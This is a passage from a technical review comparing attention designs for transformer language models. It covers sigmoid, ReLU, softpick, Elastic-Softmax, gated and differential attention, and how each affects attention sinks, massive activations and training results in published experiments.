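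Sigmoid attention does worse with fewer of these measures. Li and colleagues trained it without a length bias in their 152-million-parameter setting, and it learned more slowly than softmax and finished with a higher validation loss. They point out that without the bias, the size of a head's output grows with the length of the input. When sigmoid attention is trained well, the benefit is mostly speed. Ramapuram and colleagues report about 8 per cent faster inference in a realistic setup, because the hardware no longer computes a running sum across the input.

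In March 2026 Varre and colleagues compared the 7-billion-parameter softmax and sigmoid models that Ramapuram and colleagues had released. They ran both on random text samples and measured, for each head, the average share of total weight on its highest-scoring token. This share was far higher in the softmax heads. Both models have extra normalisation, so it can't explain the difference.

This is the largest matched comparison of the two rules, but it doesn't measure the first-token sink. A head that always copies from the previous token would look just as concentrated as one that puts all its attention on the start marker. The finding is consistent with Gu and colleagues' results at 1 billion parameters but doesn't quite extend them.

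Concentrating attention on a few tokens may also make a model more sensitive to changes in those tokens. Varre and colleagues also trained small classifiers on sequences in which every token revealed the correct label, so the model could attend to any of them and still answer correctly. A classifier with one softmax head in one layer relied on very few tokens, and changing a single token could easily flip its answer. Adding heads and layers reduced this sensitivity, since different heads settled on different tokens. A full-sized language model has hundreds of heads, so the result is at most weak evidence about real prompts.

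### Rectified weights

Sigmoid weights are never exactly zero. The simplest rule that allows exact zeros is ReLU attention:

$$a_{t,s} = \frac{\max(0,\, x_{t,s})}{n}$$

ReLU attention gives zero weight to any token with a negative score. Wortsman and colleagues proposed dividing the weights by the sequence length in 2023. Ramapuram and colleagues argue that this works for the same reason as the bias they use in sigmoid attention, because it keeps the output finite as the input grows. In Ramapuram and colleagues' tests, ReLU matched the other rules on images when the model used LayerScale and normalised queries and keys, but it was unstable and less accurate on speech.

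Zuhri, Fuadi and Aji (2025), in *Softpick*, tried to get exact zeros while staying closer to softmax:

$$a_{t,s} = \frac{\max(0,\, e^{x_{t,s}} - 1)}{\sum_{j=1}^{t} \left|e^{x_{t,j}} - 1\right|}$$

Subtracting one from the exponential gives a negative number whenever the score is negative, and the numerator then sets it to zero. The denominator sums absolute values, so tokens with negative scores get no weight but still add to the sum. If 8 tokens all have a score of −4, every weight is exactly zero. If one score rises to 4, that token gets a weight of 0.89 and the rest stay at zero.

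Softpick's denominator uses absolute values for two reasons. If it were cut off at zero like the numerator, tokens with negative scores would drop out of the formula and receive no training signal, and the remaining weights would sum to one whenever any score was positive. Zuhri and colleagues trained this rectified version for a short run of 10,000 steps at 340 million parameters, and 25.6 per cent of its heads had sinks, compared with 34.9 per cent for softmax and none for softpick. Most of the sinks remained even though a head in this version can output zero by pushing every score below zero, so a theoretical way to abstain is apparently not enough if it is hard to learn in training.

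In the same short runs, 16.4 per cent of heads still had sinks with softmax-plus-one and 8.8 per cent with a sink logit, so these designs reduced sinks but did not remove them.

In full training runs, softpick had no sink heads at either size tested, while 63.4 per cent of softmax heads were sinks at 340 million parameters and 15.0 per cent at 1.8 billion. The smaller softpick model was about as good as its softmax baseline, with a training loss only 0.004 higher. At 1.8 billion parameters, softpick's training loss was 0.12 higher, and its accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, was 43.5 per cent, compared with 49.4 per cent for softmax.

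One possible reason is dead heads. Zuhri and colleagues counted a head as dead if its output was practically zero for at least 95 per cent of tokens. In the larger model, 42.9 per cent of heads were dead after 10,000 steps and 20.9 per cent at the end of training. In the smaller model, the share fell from 17.2 to 9.1 per cent. Both shares were still falling when training stopped, so a longer run might recover some of the loss.

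Switching the dead heads off entirely hardly changed the larger model, but it cut the smaller one's LAMBADA accuracy from 37.0 to 19.0 per cent. Some heads in the smaller model that were inactive 95 per cent of the time evidently mattered in the other 5 per cent. A head that can go inactive is useful only if it also learns when to activate, and at 1.8 billion parameters, training with softpick seems to have failed to teach this to about a fifth of the heads.

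### Attention that is too spread out or too concentrated

In *Attention Needs to Focus*, Fu, Song and colleagues (2026) treat the sink as half of a larger problem. They call it "overload" when a head spreads substantial weight over so many tokens that their contents blur together, which is close to attention dilution. They call it "underload" when a head has nothing relevant to attend to, which leads to a sink. Their design, Lazy Attention, has a separate part to address each problem.

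Against overload, each head learns a bonus or penalty for every distance up to 512 tokens, on top of the usual position encoding. Against underload, they use a rule called Elastic-Softmax:

$$a'_{t,s} = \max\!\left(0,\; a_{t,s} + \frac{\tau_h}{t}\right)$$

Here $a_{t,s}$ is the ordinary softmax weight and $\tau_h$ is a learned number for each head that starts at −1. At that value, the rule subtracts $1/t$, the weight each token would have if attention were spread evenly, and sets any negative result to zero. With 8 tokens at equal scores, every softmax weight is 1/8, so the output is zero. If one of the 8 tokens instead has a weight of 0.98, it keeps 0.855. Unlike a sigmoid head, this head outputs zero whenever its scores are equal, however high or low they are. It still outputs something if the scores are uneven for no good reason.

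In small models trained on inputs of 512 tokens, Elastic-Softmax cut sink mass from 5.46 to 0.18 per cent, with a loss of 2.64 compared with 2.62 for softmax. Its attention weights summed to only about 0.40 on average, whereas softmax weights must sum to one. But the sink mass was already small under softmax, so the result is weak evidence about models in which the first token receives nearly half of the attention.

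The starting value of $\tau_h$ made a surprising difference. When it started at 0, which made the rule initially identical to softmax, sink mass ended at 4.15 per cent. Fu, Song and colleagues suggest that the model adapts to a sink early in training and then does not easily lose it. If so, a better option has to be available from the start of training.

Their ablations also help to separate the two parts. These are average accuracies on eight common-sense benchmarks at 340 million parameters:

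| Model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Softmax baseline | 47.29 |
| Sigmoid attention | 46.60 |
| Elastic-Softmax only | 47.89 |
| Learned distance biases only | 48.39 |
| Both (Lazy Attention) | 48.01 |

The model that kept ordinary softmax and only added the distance biases did best. Elastic-Softmax helped a little on its own but hurt a little when combined with the biases. The biases also mattered most when models trained on 512 tokens had to predict text in inputs of up to 2,048 tokens. Most of the full design's gain over the baseline came from the change in how the model encodes position, but someone who compared only those two models could easily credit the gain to the missing sink.

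### Weights that become too small in long inputs

Dropping the sum-to-one rule creates a new difficulty with length. Suppose one relevant token has a score of 4 and all the others have −4. If the scores stay the same as the input grows, the four rules give these weights:

| Rule | Relevant token, 1,000 tokens | All others together, 1,000 tokens | Relevant token, 100,000 tokens | All others together, 100,000 tokens |
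|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.029 | 0.97 |
| Sigmoid, $b=-\log n$ | 0.052 | 0.018 | 0.0005 | 0.018 |
| Softpick | 0.052 | 0 | 0.0005 | 0 |
| Elastic-Softmax, $\tau_h=-1$ | 0.75 | 0 | 0.029 | 0 |

At 1,000 tokens, softmax still gives the relevant token a weight of 0.75, while sigmoid attention and softpick give it about 0.05. An irrelevant token with a score of −4 adds only 0.018 to the denominator in softmax but 0.98 in softpick, and the sigmoid bias has much the same effect. Zuhri and colleagues call this problem underscoring and suspect it is why softpick did no better than softmax at finding a passkey in long text. Scaling up the scores to compensate didn't help retrieval and made training worse.

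Sigmoid attention also gives the relevant token about the same advantage over the others as softmax does, roughly three to one at 1,000 tokens. Its output is weaker but has about the same proportion of irrelevant content, so removing the sink this way does not reduce attention dilution. Softpick and Elastic-Softmax remove the irrelevant tokens in this example, and a normalisation layer after the attention step could in principle restore the strength of the remaining output. Real scores separate relevant and irrelevant tokens less cleanly, so some irrelevant tokens would score high enough to receive weight.

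One could instead keep the sigmoid bias fixed as the input grows. With the bias set for 8 tokens, the relevant token would keep its weight of 0.87 at any length, but at 1,000 tokens the irrelevant tokens would have a total weight of 2.3.

The choice of bias made a large difference in Ramapuram and colleagues' speech models, which were trained on recordings averaging 10 to 15 seconds and tested on clips of more than 30 seconds. With rotary position encoding, the kind used in most current language models, the word error rate was 9.5 per cent for softmax and 8.6 per cent for sigmoid attention with a bias of $-\log n$. It was 21.8 per cent for sigmoid attention with a learned bias that started at −10 and did not depend on length, although the same model had been as accurate as the others on shorter clips. The learned bias did not cause this failure with ALiBi, probably because ALiBi suppresses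 distant tokens and so limits their total contribution.

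## Gates on the attention output and on the values

A head can also abstain with ordinary softmax weights if the model shrinks its output afterwards. An output gate does this. Qiu and colleagues, most of them from Alibaba's Qwen team, use the formula

$$o'_t = o_t \odot \sigma(W_g h_t)$$

Here $o_t$ is the head's ordinary output at position $t$, $h_t$ is the current token's hidden state after normalisation, and $W_g$ is a learned matrix. The symbol $\odot$ means that each entry of the sigmoid multiplies one coordinate of the output.

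In the earlier example of a head that copies information from names, softmax gives an output of about 3 when none of the four tokens is relevant. A gate of $\sigma(-4)$, or 0.018, reduces this to 0.05. The attention weights still sum to one, but while the gate is nearly closed, their distribution across tokens barely affects the output, so moving them to the first token has little benefit.

A sink logit also acts as a gate, which opens when the current query matches some key well, whereas the output gate depends only on the current hidden state. The output gate can therefore close despite a strong match, and it doesn't weaken as the input grows, because its formula doesn't include the number of tokens. However, if no earlier layer has recorded in the hidden state that the text contains no name, the gate can still open where a name would be useful. The head must then output an average of irrelevant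 values or fall back on a sink. Like a sink logit, the output gate leaves the ratios between tokens' weights unchanged, so it doesn't reduce attention dilution.

### Which gates remove the sink

Qiu and colleagues tried gates in five places: on the queries, on the keys, on the values, on each head's output, and on the layer's output after it has mixed the heads together. Most of these gates can't bring a single head's output to zero. A query gate that closes completely sets every score to zero, so the head outputs an even average of the values instead of zero. A closed key gate gives its token a score of zero, which isn't low if the other scores are negative. A gate after the mixing step can't remove one head's output without affecting the rest. Only the gates on the values and on the heads' outputs clearly improved the models, and they measured sinks for these two positions.

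They also varied the output gate. A per-dimension gate has a separate multiplier for each of the 128 coordinates of each head's output, and a per-head gate has one multiplier for the whole head. A shared gate applies the same 128 multipliers to all 32 heads. An input-independent gate uses the same learned multipliers for every token. Another version used the gate $0.5 + 0.5\,\sigma(\cdot)$, which cannot fall below one half.

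The models were mixtures of experts with 15 billion parameters, about 2.5 billion of them active for each token. Each was trained on 400 billion tokens, in sequences of 4,096. The last column gives the largest activation in each layer, averaged over layers.

| Gate | Average gate value | Sink mass | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | – | 0.467 | 1,053 |
| Output, per dimension | 0.116 | 0.048 | 94 |
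| Output, per head | 0.172 | 0.073 | 98 |
| Output, shared across heads | 0.271 | 0.301 | 286 |
| Value, per dimension | 0.221 | 0.297 | 125 |
| Output, input-independent | 0.335 | 0.364 | 471 |
| Output, at least one half | 0.653 | 0.451 | 892 |

The per-dimension output gate nearly eliminates the sink. In layer 21, where the baseline's sink is strongest, the first token's share of attention falls from 83 to 4 per cent. Extra parameters can't explain this reduction. The shared gate adds as many parameters as the per-dimension gate, 201 million, but leaves a sink mass of 0.301, while the per-head gate adds only 1.6 million and lowers it to 0.073. The reduction seems to depend on being able to close each head separately.

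The gate with a floor of one half is the cleanest test of abstention. It still depends on the current token, differs between heads and adds a non-linearity, but it can't fall to zero. With this gate, the sink is almost as strong as in the baseline. The gate averages 0.653, which means the sigmoid inside it averages 0.31, so training pushed the gate well towards its floor.

The input-independent gate helps show how far to trust smaller differences in the table. It multiplies the head's output by constants, which the model could absorb into the linear map that follows, so it lets the model compute nothing that the baseline can't. Yet sink mass was 0.364 with this gate and 0.467 without it. The constants may have changed the course of training, or two runs may differ this much by chance. Either way, a difference of 0.1 in this table is not good evidence about abstention. The fall to 0.048 is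 far too large to dismiss for these reasons.

When the sink mass falls, the attention that the first token loses doesn't necessarily all go to relevant text. In the model with per-dimension gates, the average absolute value of the heads' outputs was 0.71 before the gate and 0.05 after it. The value after the gate is close to the ungated baseline's, which led Qiu and colleagues to suggest that the gate and the sink may both filter out irrelevant information. Much of the attention that left the first token presumably now falls on ordinary tokens in heads whose gates are nearly closed.

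### An independent test with 7-billion-parameter models

Sun and colleagues repeated the comparison in March 2026 with a different architecture and different data. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama-style models on 100 billion tokens each and varied both what the gate depended on and how many multipliers it had.

| Gate depends on | Multipliers | Perplexity | Share of sink heads | Largest activation |
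|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate (baseline) | – | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Current hidden state | one per dimension | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| Current hidden state | one per head | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| Current hidden state | one for all heads | 10.2 | 31.2% | 316 |
| Nothing (constant) | one per dimension | 10.1 | 42.2% | 1,922 |
| Nothing (constant) | one per head | 10.1 | 41.3% | 1,884 |
| Nothing (constant) | one for all heads | 10.2 | 44.3% | 1,797 |
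| Position in the text | – | 10.1 | 41.1% | 1,755 |
| Token embedding | – | 10.0 | 31.1% | 1,966 |

The sink almost disappears when each head has its own gate that depends on the current hidden state, and most of it remains otherwise. The pattern is the same in Qiu and colleagues' models, although their table reports sink mass and this one reports the number of sink heads.

The last row helps show that the gate needs context. A token embedding is the vector the model assigns to a word before processing any context, so a gate that depends only on it can close at every comma, for example, but can't distinguish one comma from another. Such a gate removed about a third of the sink heads. Removing most of the rest took a gate that could also use what earlier layers had computed about the text. Sun and colleagues conclude that the sink is itself a learned gate that depends on context, and that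 the model stops using it when a better one is available.

Perplexity barely changed, so removing the sink evidently didn't make these models noticeably better or worse at predicting text. The model with a token-embedding gate and the one with per-dimension gates both had a perplexity of 10.0, although the first had about seven times as many sink heads. Qiu and colleagues found a clearer improvement in perplexity with their gates, but the gates also change other things that could explain it.

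A well-trained model can have strong sinks. When Sun and colleagues trained the ungated model on 200 billion tokens, its perplexity improved from 10.1 to 9.5 and its share of heads with sinks rose from 46.0 to 63.3 per cent. When the learning rate was too low, perplexity was 11.8 and only 18.6 per cent of heads had sinks.

### Why massive activations and sinks separate

Qiu and colleagues' seven models rank in the same order by largest activation as by sink mass, but the two measures change by very different amounts. The value gate reduces the largest activation by 88 per cent and sink mass by only 36 per cent. Sun and colleagues likewise found that when they rescaled the hidden state in other ways, strong sinks remained after the massive activations had gone.

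Sun and colleagues also found that changes in training alone can move the share of sink heads and the largest activation in opposite directions. The longer training run raised the share of sink heads but halved the largest activation, from 3,818 to 1,848. In another run, they trained only on predictions at positions 1,024 to 4,096 of each text. The share of sink heads dropped to 13.0 per cent, while the largest activation rose to 38,470. They take this as evidence that sinks mainly help heads ignore distant text when nearby words are enough for the prediction. The activation can grow this much without strengthening the sink because, once it dominates the hidden state, making it larger changes little after normalisation.

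A further reason concerns how the first token's value vector changes during training. In *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*, Kim, Shin and Park (2026) write the gradient of the loss $L$ with respect to that vector as

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial v_1} = \sum_t a_{t,1}\, \big(g_t \odot \delta_t\big)$$

where $g_t$ is the output gate at position $t$ and $\delta_t$ is the gradient at the head's gated output. Without a gate, every $g_t$ is 1. A first token that receives attention from nearly every position also collects a gradient from nearly every position. In an ungated model of 410 million parameters, the first token's value gradient was on average 25 times as large as that of a typical token. In a matched model with output gates it was 5.7 times as large.

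Kim and colleagues build on Chen and Yao's proposal that massive activations are a response to this pressure. Normalisation divides a hidden state by its length, so a longer hidden state passes a smaller gradient back to earlier layers. If Chen and Yao are right, anything that weakens the gradient should also shrink the activations, even if the attention weights stay the same. A value gate can also weaken the gradient, because closing it on the first token reduces every term in the sum. That would explain why Qiu and colleagues' value gate removed most of the massive activations but left much of the sink. Kim and colleagues compare output gates with value gates only in theory, but they confirmed the output gate's effect in a released model of about 1 billion parameters. They held the attention weights and the incoming gradients fixed and recalculated the first token's gradient with and without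 the gate.

### The sink as a shared pattern in the outputs

Kim and colleagues trained matched models with the Pythia architecture and 410 million parameters on 15 billion tokens. The gated model has smaller feed-forward layers to offset the gate's parameters, which makes the comparison fairer than simply adding a gate to the baseline. Kim and colleagues also trained a matched pair with 2.8 billion parameters.

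| | 410 million, no gate | 410 million, output gate | 2.8 billion, no gate | 2.8 billion, output gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sink mass | 0.084 | 0.013 | 0.147 | 0.011 |
| First token's value gradient, relative to others | 25.4 | 5.7 | 28.2 | 4.3 |
| Largest eigenvalue, relative to the noise limit | 18.4 | 12.5 | 24.2 | 15.5 |
| Effective number of patterns | 89 | 153 | 111 | 185 |

The last two rows come from the spectral analysis. If many positions put much of their weight on the first token, their outputs all contain a multiple of the same value vector, so they vary together. Kim and colleagues calculate how strongly the outputs at every pair of positions vary together and break the result into independent patterns, each with an eigenvalue that measures how much of the variation it accounts for. They compare the largest eigenvalue with the limit expected if the outputs were random noise.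 A sink should produce an eigenvalue above that limit, and a gate that suppresses the sink should lower that eigenvalue.

The gate lowers the largest eigenvalue and spreads the variation over more patterns. But the largest eigenvalue is still more than ten times the noise limit in both gated models, so the outputs remain highly structured. This is unsurprising, since useful attention also creates shared patterns. Removing the part associated with sinks from the ungated outputs also lowers the largest eigenvalue in most layers, but the gate usually lowers it further, so the gate's effect isn't limited to the sink.

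The gate also removes nearly the same share of energy (squared size) from patterns that align closely with sinks as from those that don't. In the released 1-billion-parameter model, it kept 4.7 per cent of the energy of the most closely aligned patterns and 4.4 per cent for the least aligned. A difference appeared only after Kim and colleagues put all the output coordinates on the same scale. The gate then kept 74 per cent of the variance of the most aligned patterns and 95 per cent for the least aligned. This evidence suggests that the output gate strongly dampens patterns in general, with some extra effect on sink patterns.

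The gate also leaves the sink's location largely unchanged. Kim and colleagues trained another pair of 410-million-parameter models on text with a marker at the end of each document, then inserted the marker at different points in otherwise identical inputs. The strongest sink moved to the marker in 88 to 95 per cent of cases without the gate and in 71 to 99 per cent with it. When the marker stood three-quarters of the way through the text, it received average attention of 0.237 in the ungated model and 0.086 in the gated one. Rizwan and colleagues found that gating did not reproduce the published drop in sink mass at all in much smaller models, of about a million parameters.

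### Why a value gate cannot replace the sink

A value gate multiplies each token's value vector before the head adds the values together:

$$o_t = \sum_{s=1}^{t} a_{t,s}\, g_s\, v_s$$

The gate $g_s$ depends on the attended token $s$ but not on the current position $t$. Suppose the fourth token in the running example is a name with a value of 4, and the head should copy it to one later position but add nothing at another. The gate on the name must be open for the copy, so it is open for both positions. The position where the head should add nothing must therefore direct its attention to some token with a closed gate, and the first token is again the obvious choice.

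The value gate is thus a new way to make the first token's value small, but the head still has to put its surplus attention on that token. An output gate can close at one position and open at another with the same attention weights. Kim and colleagues make the same point in matrix form, showing that for given attention weights, a value gate doesn't change the pattern of the first token's contributions across positions, while an output gate can rescale the contribution at each position separately.

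This fits Qiu and colleagues' result of 0.297 for the value gate. That is only slightly lower than the 0.364 they got with constant multipliers, which give the model no new way to abstain.

In *Value-State Gated Attention for Mitigating Extreme-Token Phenomena in Transformers*, Bu, Zhong and colleagues (2025) argue that a value gate works much better if the model computes it from the value vector itself:

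$$g_s = \sigma(w \cdot v_s)$$

Their argument concerns a feedback loop that Guo and colleagues described in 2024. When a token receives a lot of unneeded attention, training shrinks its value vector to limit the damage. The small value vector then makes the token an even safer place for surplus attention. With the gate, the gradient for the value vector becomes

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial v_s} = \sum_t a_{t,s}\,\Big(g_s I + g_s(1-g_s)\, w\, v_s^{\top}\Big)\,\delta_t$$

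where $I$ is the identity matrix. As the gate closes, $g_s$ approaches zero and so does the whole expression. Training then stops shrinking the value vector, however much attention the token receives.

The algebra is right, but it isn't a reason to prefer this gate to one computed from the token's hidden state, the alternative that Bu and colleagues criticise. The gradient for that older gate is $\sum_t a_{t,s}\, g_s\, \delta_t$, which also vanishes when the gate closes. Since the value vector is a linear function of the hidden state, the older gate can compute anything the new one can, so any advantage of the new gate must come from how training proceeds. Kim and colleagues also point out that the extra term can enlarge the gradient when the gate is only partly closed.

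Bu and colleagues tested the design on a synthetic task. At most positions, the next token depends only on the current one, so attention doesn't help. After certain trigger tokens, the model must copy the token just before the trigger. The ordinary transformer developed a strong sink on the start marker, and a gate computed from the hidden state weakened that sink. With the new gate, the model spread its attention fairly evenly, and the start marker kept a value vector of normal length.

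This result is surprising for a value gate. Almost any ordinary token might come just before a trigger, so its gate has to stay open in case the model must copy it. A position that spreads its attention evenly over such tokens would therefore receive a mixture of their contents.

The likely explanation is in the paper's appendix, where the formula for several heads differs from the one in the main text. The appendix formula multiplies a head's output at each position by a gate computed from the value vector at that same position, which makes it an output gate. This gate can close at ordinary positions and open after triggers, as the task requires. If the experiments used this version, they support Qiu and colleagues' finding about output gates and provide no evidence that a gate on the attended tokens can remove the sink.

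Bu and colleagues also trained two small language models, BERT and OPT-125m, for which they report extreme activations but not sink mass. Gating helped most clearly when they rounded the numbers inside the models to 8 bits to save memory. Rounding raised the ordinary OPT model's perplexity from 15.95 to 43.78, but the gated model's only from 15.49 to 16.42. Extreme activations make rounding less accurate because they force a coarse scale on all the other numbers, so reducing them is useful whether or not the sink shrinks.

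### Output gates in production models

Output gates were soon used in large released models. Qiu and colleagues note in the published version of their paper that Qwen3-Next uses their most effective gate. Alibaba Cloud's announcement, *Qwen3-Next*, describes a model with 80 billion parameters. Three-quarters of its layers use Gated DeltaNet, a form of linear attention that stores a fixed-size summary of the text, and the rest use standard attention with an output gate. Alibaba Cloud credits the gate with helping to eliminate attention sinks and massive activations, but gives no measurements of either for the model.

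Gated attention is simple to implement. In *gated attention*, the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka explains that Qwen3-Next computes the gate values in the same step as the queries. The model then multiplies the heads' outputs by the sigmoid of those values, he writes, just before mixing the outputs. In Qiu and colleagues' experiments, gating added less than 2 per cent to running time. Alibaba kept combining Gated DeltaNet with gated attention from Qwen3.5 through Qwen3.8, according to LMSYS's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026).

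Moonshot AI uses a similar mixture in a much larger model. The model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters and 93 layers. Of these layers, 69 use the company's own linear attention and 24 use gated multi-head latent attention, a memory-saving form of softmax attention. The configuration file, which SemiAnalysis quotes, confirms that those 24 layers use an output gate. Moonshot AI released a successor, K3.1 Pro, in November 2026. Raschka reports in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* that those 24 layers are still gated in K3.1 Pro but attend to a selection of tokens instead of all of them.

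These models show that output gates work at very large scale, but they provide little evidence about sinks or in-context errors. Most of their layers don't use softmax attention, so those layers have no sink of the usual kind. Rizwan and colleagues point out that the Kimi K3 report gives benchmark scores but no sink measurements. A good score on long documents could come from the linear layers, the position encoding or the training data as easily as from the gate.

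Some developers combine the gate with another way of suppressing unneeded attention. *Motif 3* (2026), the technical report on another language model, describes a per-dimension gate on the output of differential attention, which subtracts one attention map from another.

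## Differential attention: subtracting one attention map from another

An output gate shrinks what a head has already computed. Differential attention instead changes the attention weights themselves. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Differential Transformer*, introduced it with the formula

$$o_t = \sum_{s=1}^{t} \left(a^{(1)}_{t,s} - \lambda\, a^{(2)}_{t,s}\right) v_s$$

The main map is $a^{(1)}$ and the subtracted map is $a^{(2)}$. Each is an ordinary softmax map with its own queries and keys, and both use the same values. To keep the model the same size, the design has half as many heads, each with value vectors twice as long.

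The multiplier $\lambda$ is a learned number that all heads in a layer share, and it doesn't depend on the text. In layer $l$ it is

$$\lambda = e^{\lambda_{q1}\cdot\lambda_{k1}} - e^{\lambda_{q2}\cdot\lambda_{k2}} + \lambda_{\text{init}}, \qquad \lambda_{\text{init}} = 0.8 - 0.6\,e^{-0.3(l-1)}$$

where $\lambda_{q1}$, $\lambda_{k1}$, $\lambda_{q2}$ and $\lambda_{k2}$ are learned vectors. Training starts with $\lambda$ at $\lambda_{\text{init}}$, which is 0.2 in the first layer, 0.62 in the fifth and almost 0.8 in the deepest layers.

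After the subtraction, the model divides each head's output by its root mean square, which brings all heads to the same scale. It then multiplies the result by the constant $1-\lambda_{\text{init}}$, which keeps the gradients close to those of an ordinary transformer.

In the original design, each softmax map sums to one, so the weights left after the subtraction sum to $1-\lambda$ at every position, whatever the text contains. In the example of the head that copies names, two even maps with $\lambda = 0.8$ reduce the output on four irrelevant tokens from about 3 to 0.6, but the normalisation then scales it back up to the standard size. A head in this design therefore can't abstain by making its output small. At best, it can produce an output in a direction that the next linear step discards.

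Li and colleagues greatly weakened the sink in small softmax models just by rescaling each head's output. So if a differential transformer has a weaker sink than its baseline, the cause may be the normalisation rather than the subtraction.

### The noise-cancelling argument

*Differential Transformer* compares the subtraction to noise-cancelling headphones and to differential amplifiers, circuits that output the difference between two signals so that interference common to both disappears. On this account, both maps put weight on irrelevant text, and subtracting one from the other leaves the relevant part. Suppose a head divides its attention between a sink, the answer to a question, and all the other text:

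| | Sink | Answer | Other text | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main map | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 1.00 |
| Subtracted map | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Difference with $\lambda = 0.8$ | 0.08 | 0.21 | −0.09 | 0.20 |

The sink takes most of the weight in both maps, but subtracting one from the other nearly cancels it. Its share of total absolute weight falls from 60 per cent in the main map to 21 per cent in the difference, while the answer's share rises from 25 to 55 per cent. With most of its weight cancelled, the sink can be harmless even without a short value vector.

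The example works because the subtracted map gives the answer very little weight, but the formula does not require this. If the subtracted map were (0.65, 0.25, 0.10), the difference would be (0.08, 0.05, 0.07), and the answer's share would be 25 per cent, the same as in the main map. Noise-cancelling headphones have a microphone that picks up the outside noise, whereas a differential head has only two learned maps of the same text, trained solely on how well the model predicts the next token. Training may teach the subtracted map to contain mostly noise, but checking this requires looking at trained models.

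Subtraction can also change the ratios between tokens' weights, which a sink logit or an output gate can't. Suppose one token is relevant and 4,095 others all have the same lower score. With ordinary softmax, the relevant token's score must be 12.9 higher for the others to get less than 1 per cent of the weight in total. If it is only 8.3 higher, the relevant token gets half the weight. But if a perfectly even map is then subtracted with $\lambda$ at 0.5, the other tokens' weights cancel almost completely and the relevant token keeps its weight of 0.5.

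This example has no attention sink, so differential attention can reduce attention dilution directly. That alone might help a model retrieve facts better.

### Sinks inside the two maps

The 2024 paper doesn't report the first token's share of attention in each component map of a trained model, so we can't tell from it whether both maps keep a sink.

*Understanding Differential Transformer Unchains Pretrained Self-Attentions* (Kong, Jang and Kwak, 2025) provides the closest evidence on softmax maps. Kong and colleagues trained a 0.4-billion-parameter differential model on about 30 billion tokens and compared its two maps. The maps were very similar overall but agreed much less on the 5 per cent of tokens with the most attention in each sequence. They interpret this as selective cancellation, in which subtraction removes shared patterns on unimportant tokens and preserves the weights on important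 ones.

This partly supports the noise-cancelling account, but it doesn't show what happens to the sink. A sink would usually fall in the top 5 per cent of tokens, where the maps agree least. In a sequence of 4,096, that group has about 200 tokens, so we can infer little about the sink from their average.

Kong and colleagues also found that differential attention was less sparse than softmax, although the 2024 paper says it produces sparse patterns. Except in the lowest layers, fewer of its weights were close to zero, and their entropy was higher. Either a weaker net sink or more evenly spread noise would raise the entropy.

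In *Threshold Differential Attention for Sink-Free, Ultra-Sparse, and Non-Dispersive Language Modeling*, Huang, Ding and colleagues (2026) plotted the largest weight in each layer of a small model with a related design. The peaks were much higher in each of the two maps than in their difference, so large weights evidently cancelled. However, this model uses a threshold instead of softmax, the input was a single nine-word sentence, and the peaks may not have been on the first token.

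### Smaller activations

*Differential Transformer* does report activations, for two matched models of about 3 billion parameters run on 400,000 tokens:

| | Softmax, largest | Differential, largest | Softmax, median | Differential, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention scores before softmax | 318.0 | 38.8 | 5.4 | 3.3 |
| Hidden states | 3,608.6 | 1,688.2 | 0.6 | 1.2 |

The largest attention score falls by 88 per cent. This fits the arithmetic above, since a head that can cancel small weights doesn't need such large margins to suppress irrelevant tokens. Smaller scores are also easier to store in few bits. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible sentence endings, the differential model with scores rounded to 4 bits was about as accurate as the softmax model with 6 bits.

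The largest hidden-state value falls by only 53 per cent and is still about 1,400 times the median, so the differential model has massive activations. This doesn't prove that it has sinks, since either can occur without the other. But the model still normalises the hidden state before each attention step, and Sun and colleagues attribute the usual link between massive activations and sinks to this practice. The conditions for a sink in each component map are therefore still present.

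### Version 2

In January 2026 the Microsoft researchers published a redesign. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Transformer V2*, use

$$o_t = \sum_{s=1}^{t} \left(a^{(1)}_{t,s} - \sigma(\ell_t)\, a^{(2)}_{t,s}\right) v_s$$

where each head computes $\ell_t$ from the current token's hidden state. The multiplier now differs between tokens and between heads, and the sigmoid keeps it between 0 and 1. V2 also drops the per-head normalisation and the constant that followed it. It has twice as many query heads as the baseline and the same number of key and value heads, and the two maps in a pair share their keys and values and differ only in their queries. Generating text is therefore about as fast as with an ordinary transformer, whereas the original had to load its stored values twice.

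Ye and colleagues dropped the normalisation because it made large training runs unstable. If value vectors have equal length and point in unrelated directions, a head that attends evenly to $n$ tokens produces an output about $1/\sqrt{n}$ times as long as a single value vector. For 8,192 tokens, the normalisation then magnifies the output about 90 times, and it also magnifies the gradients. At high learning rates, the original design's gradients grew more than an ordinary transformer's late in training and varied more. The original design needed the normalisation mainly because it used double-length values and a single $\lambda$ for all tokens, and V2 uses neither.

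Under the same assumptions about value vectors, a softmax head's output must be at least $1/\sqrt{n}$ times as long as a value vector, while a V2 head's output can be anywhere between 0 and $\sqrt{2}$ times as long. A softmax head can produce an output below its minimum by attending to the sink, which has a short value vector.

When the two maps are identical, the V2 formula reduces to

$$o_t = \big(1-\sigma(\ell_t)\big)\sum_{s=1}^{t} a_{t,s}\,v_s = \sigma(-\ell_t)\sum_{s=1}^{t} a_{t,s}\,v_s$$

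This is the per-head output gate. It gives V2 a way to make a head's output close to zero that the original lacked, and the current token controls when this happens. Control by the current token seems to matter, since Wang found in small models that the sink remains when each value's gate depends only on that value.

The head can close only if its two maps match. They could match by both putting nearly all their weight on the first token. Because the maps share keys, a first-token key that scores highly with one query may easily score highly with the other. V2 might therefore keep a strong sink in both maps even when the net weight on the first token is close to zero.

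Ye and colleagues write that letting the output approach zero is particularly important and can help eliminate attention sinks, but they report no sink measurements for the component maps or the difference between them. In large training runs that were still in progress, including one of a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, the loss was 0.02 to 0.03 lower than an ordinary transformer's after a trillion tokens. Loss and gradients also spiked less often, and the largest activations were smaller. They left tests on long inputs for later.

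### Other explanations for the gains

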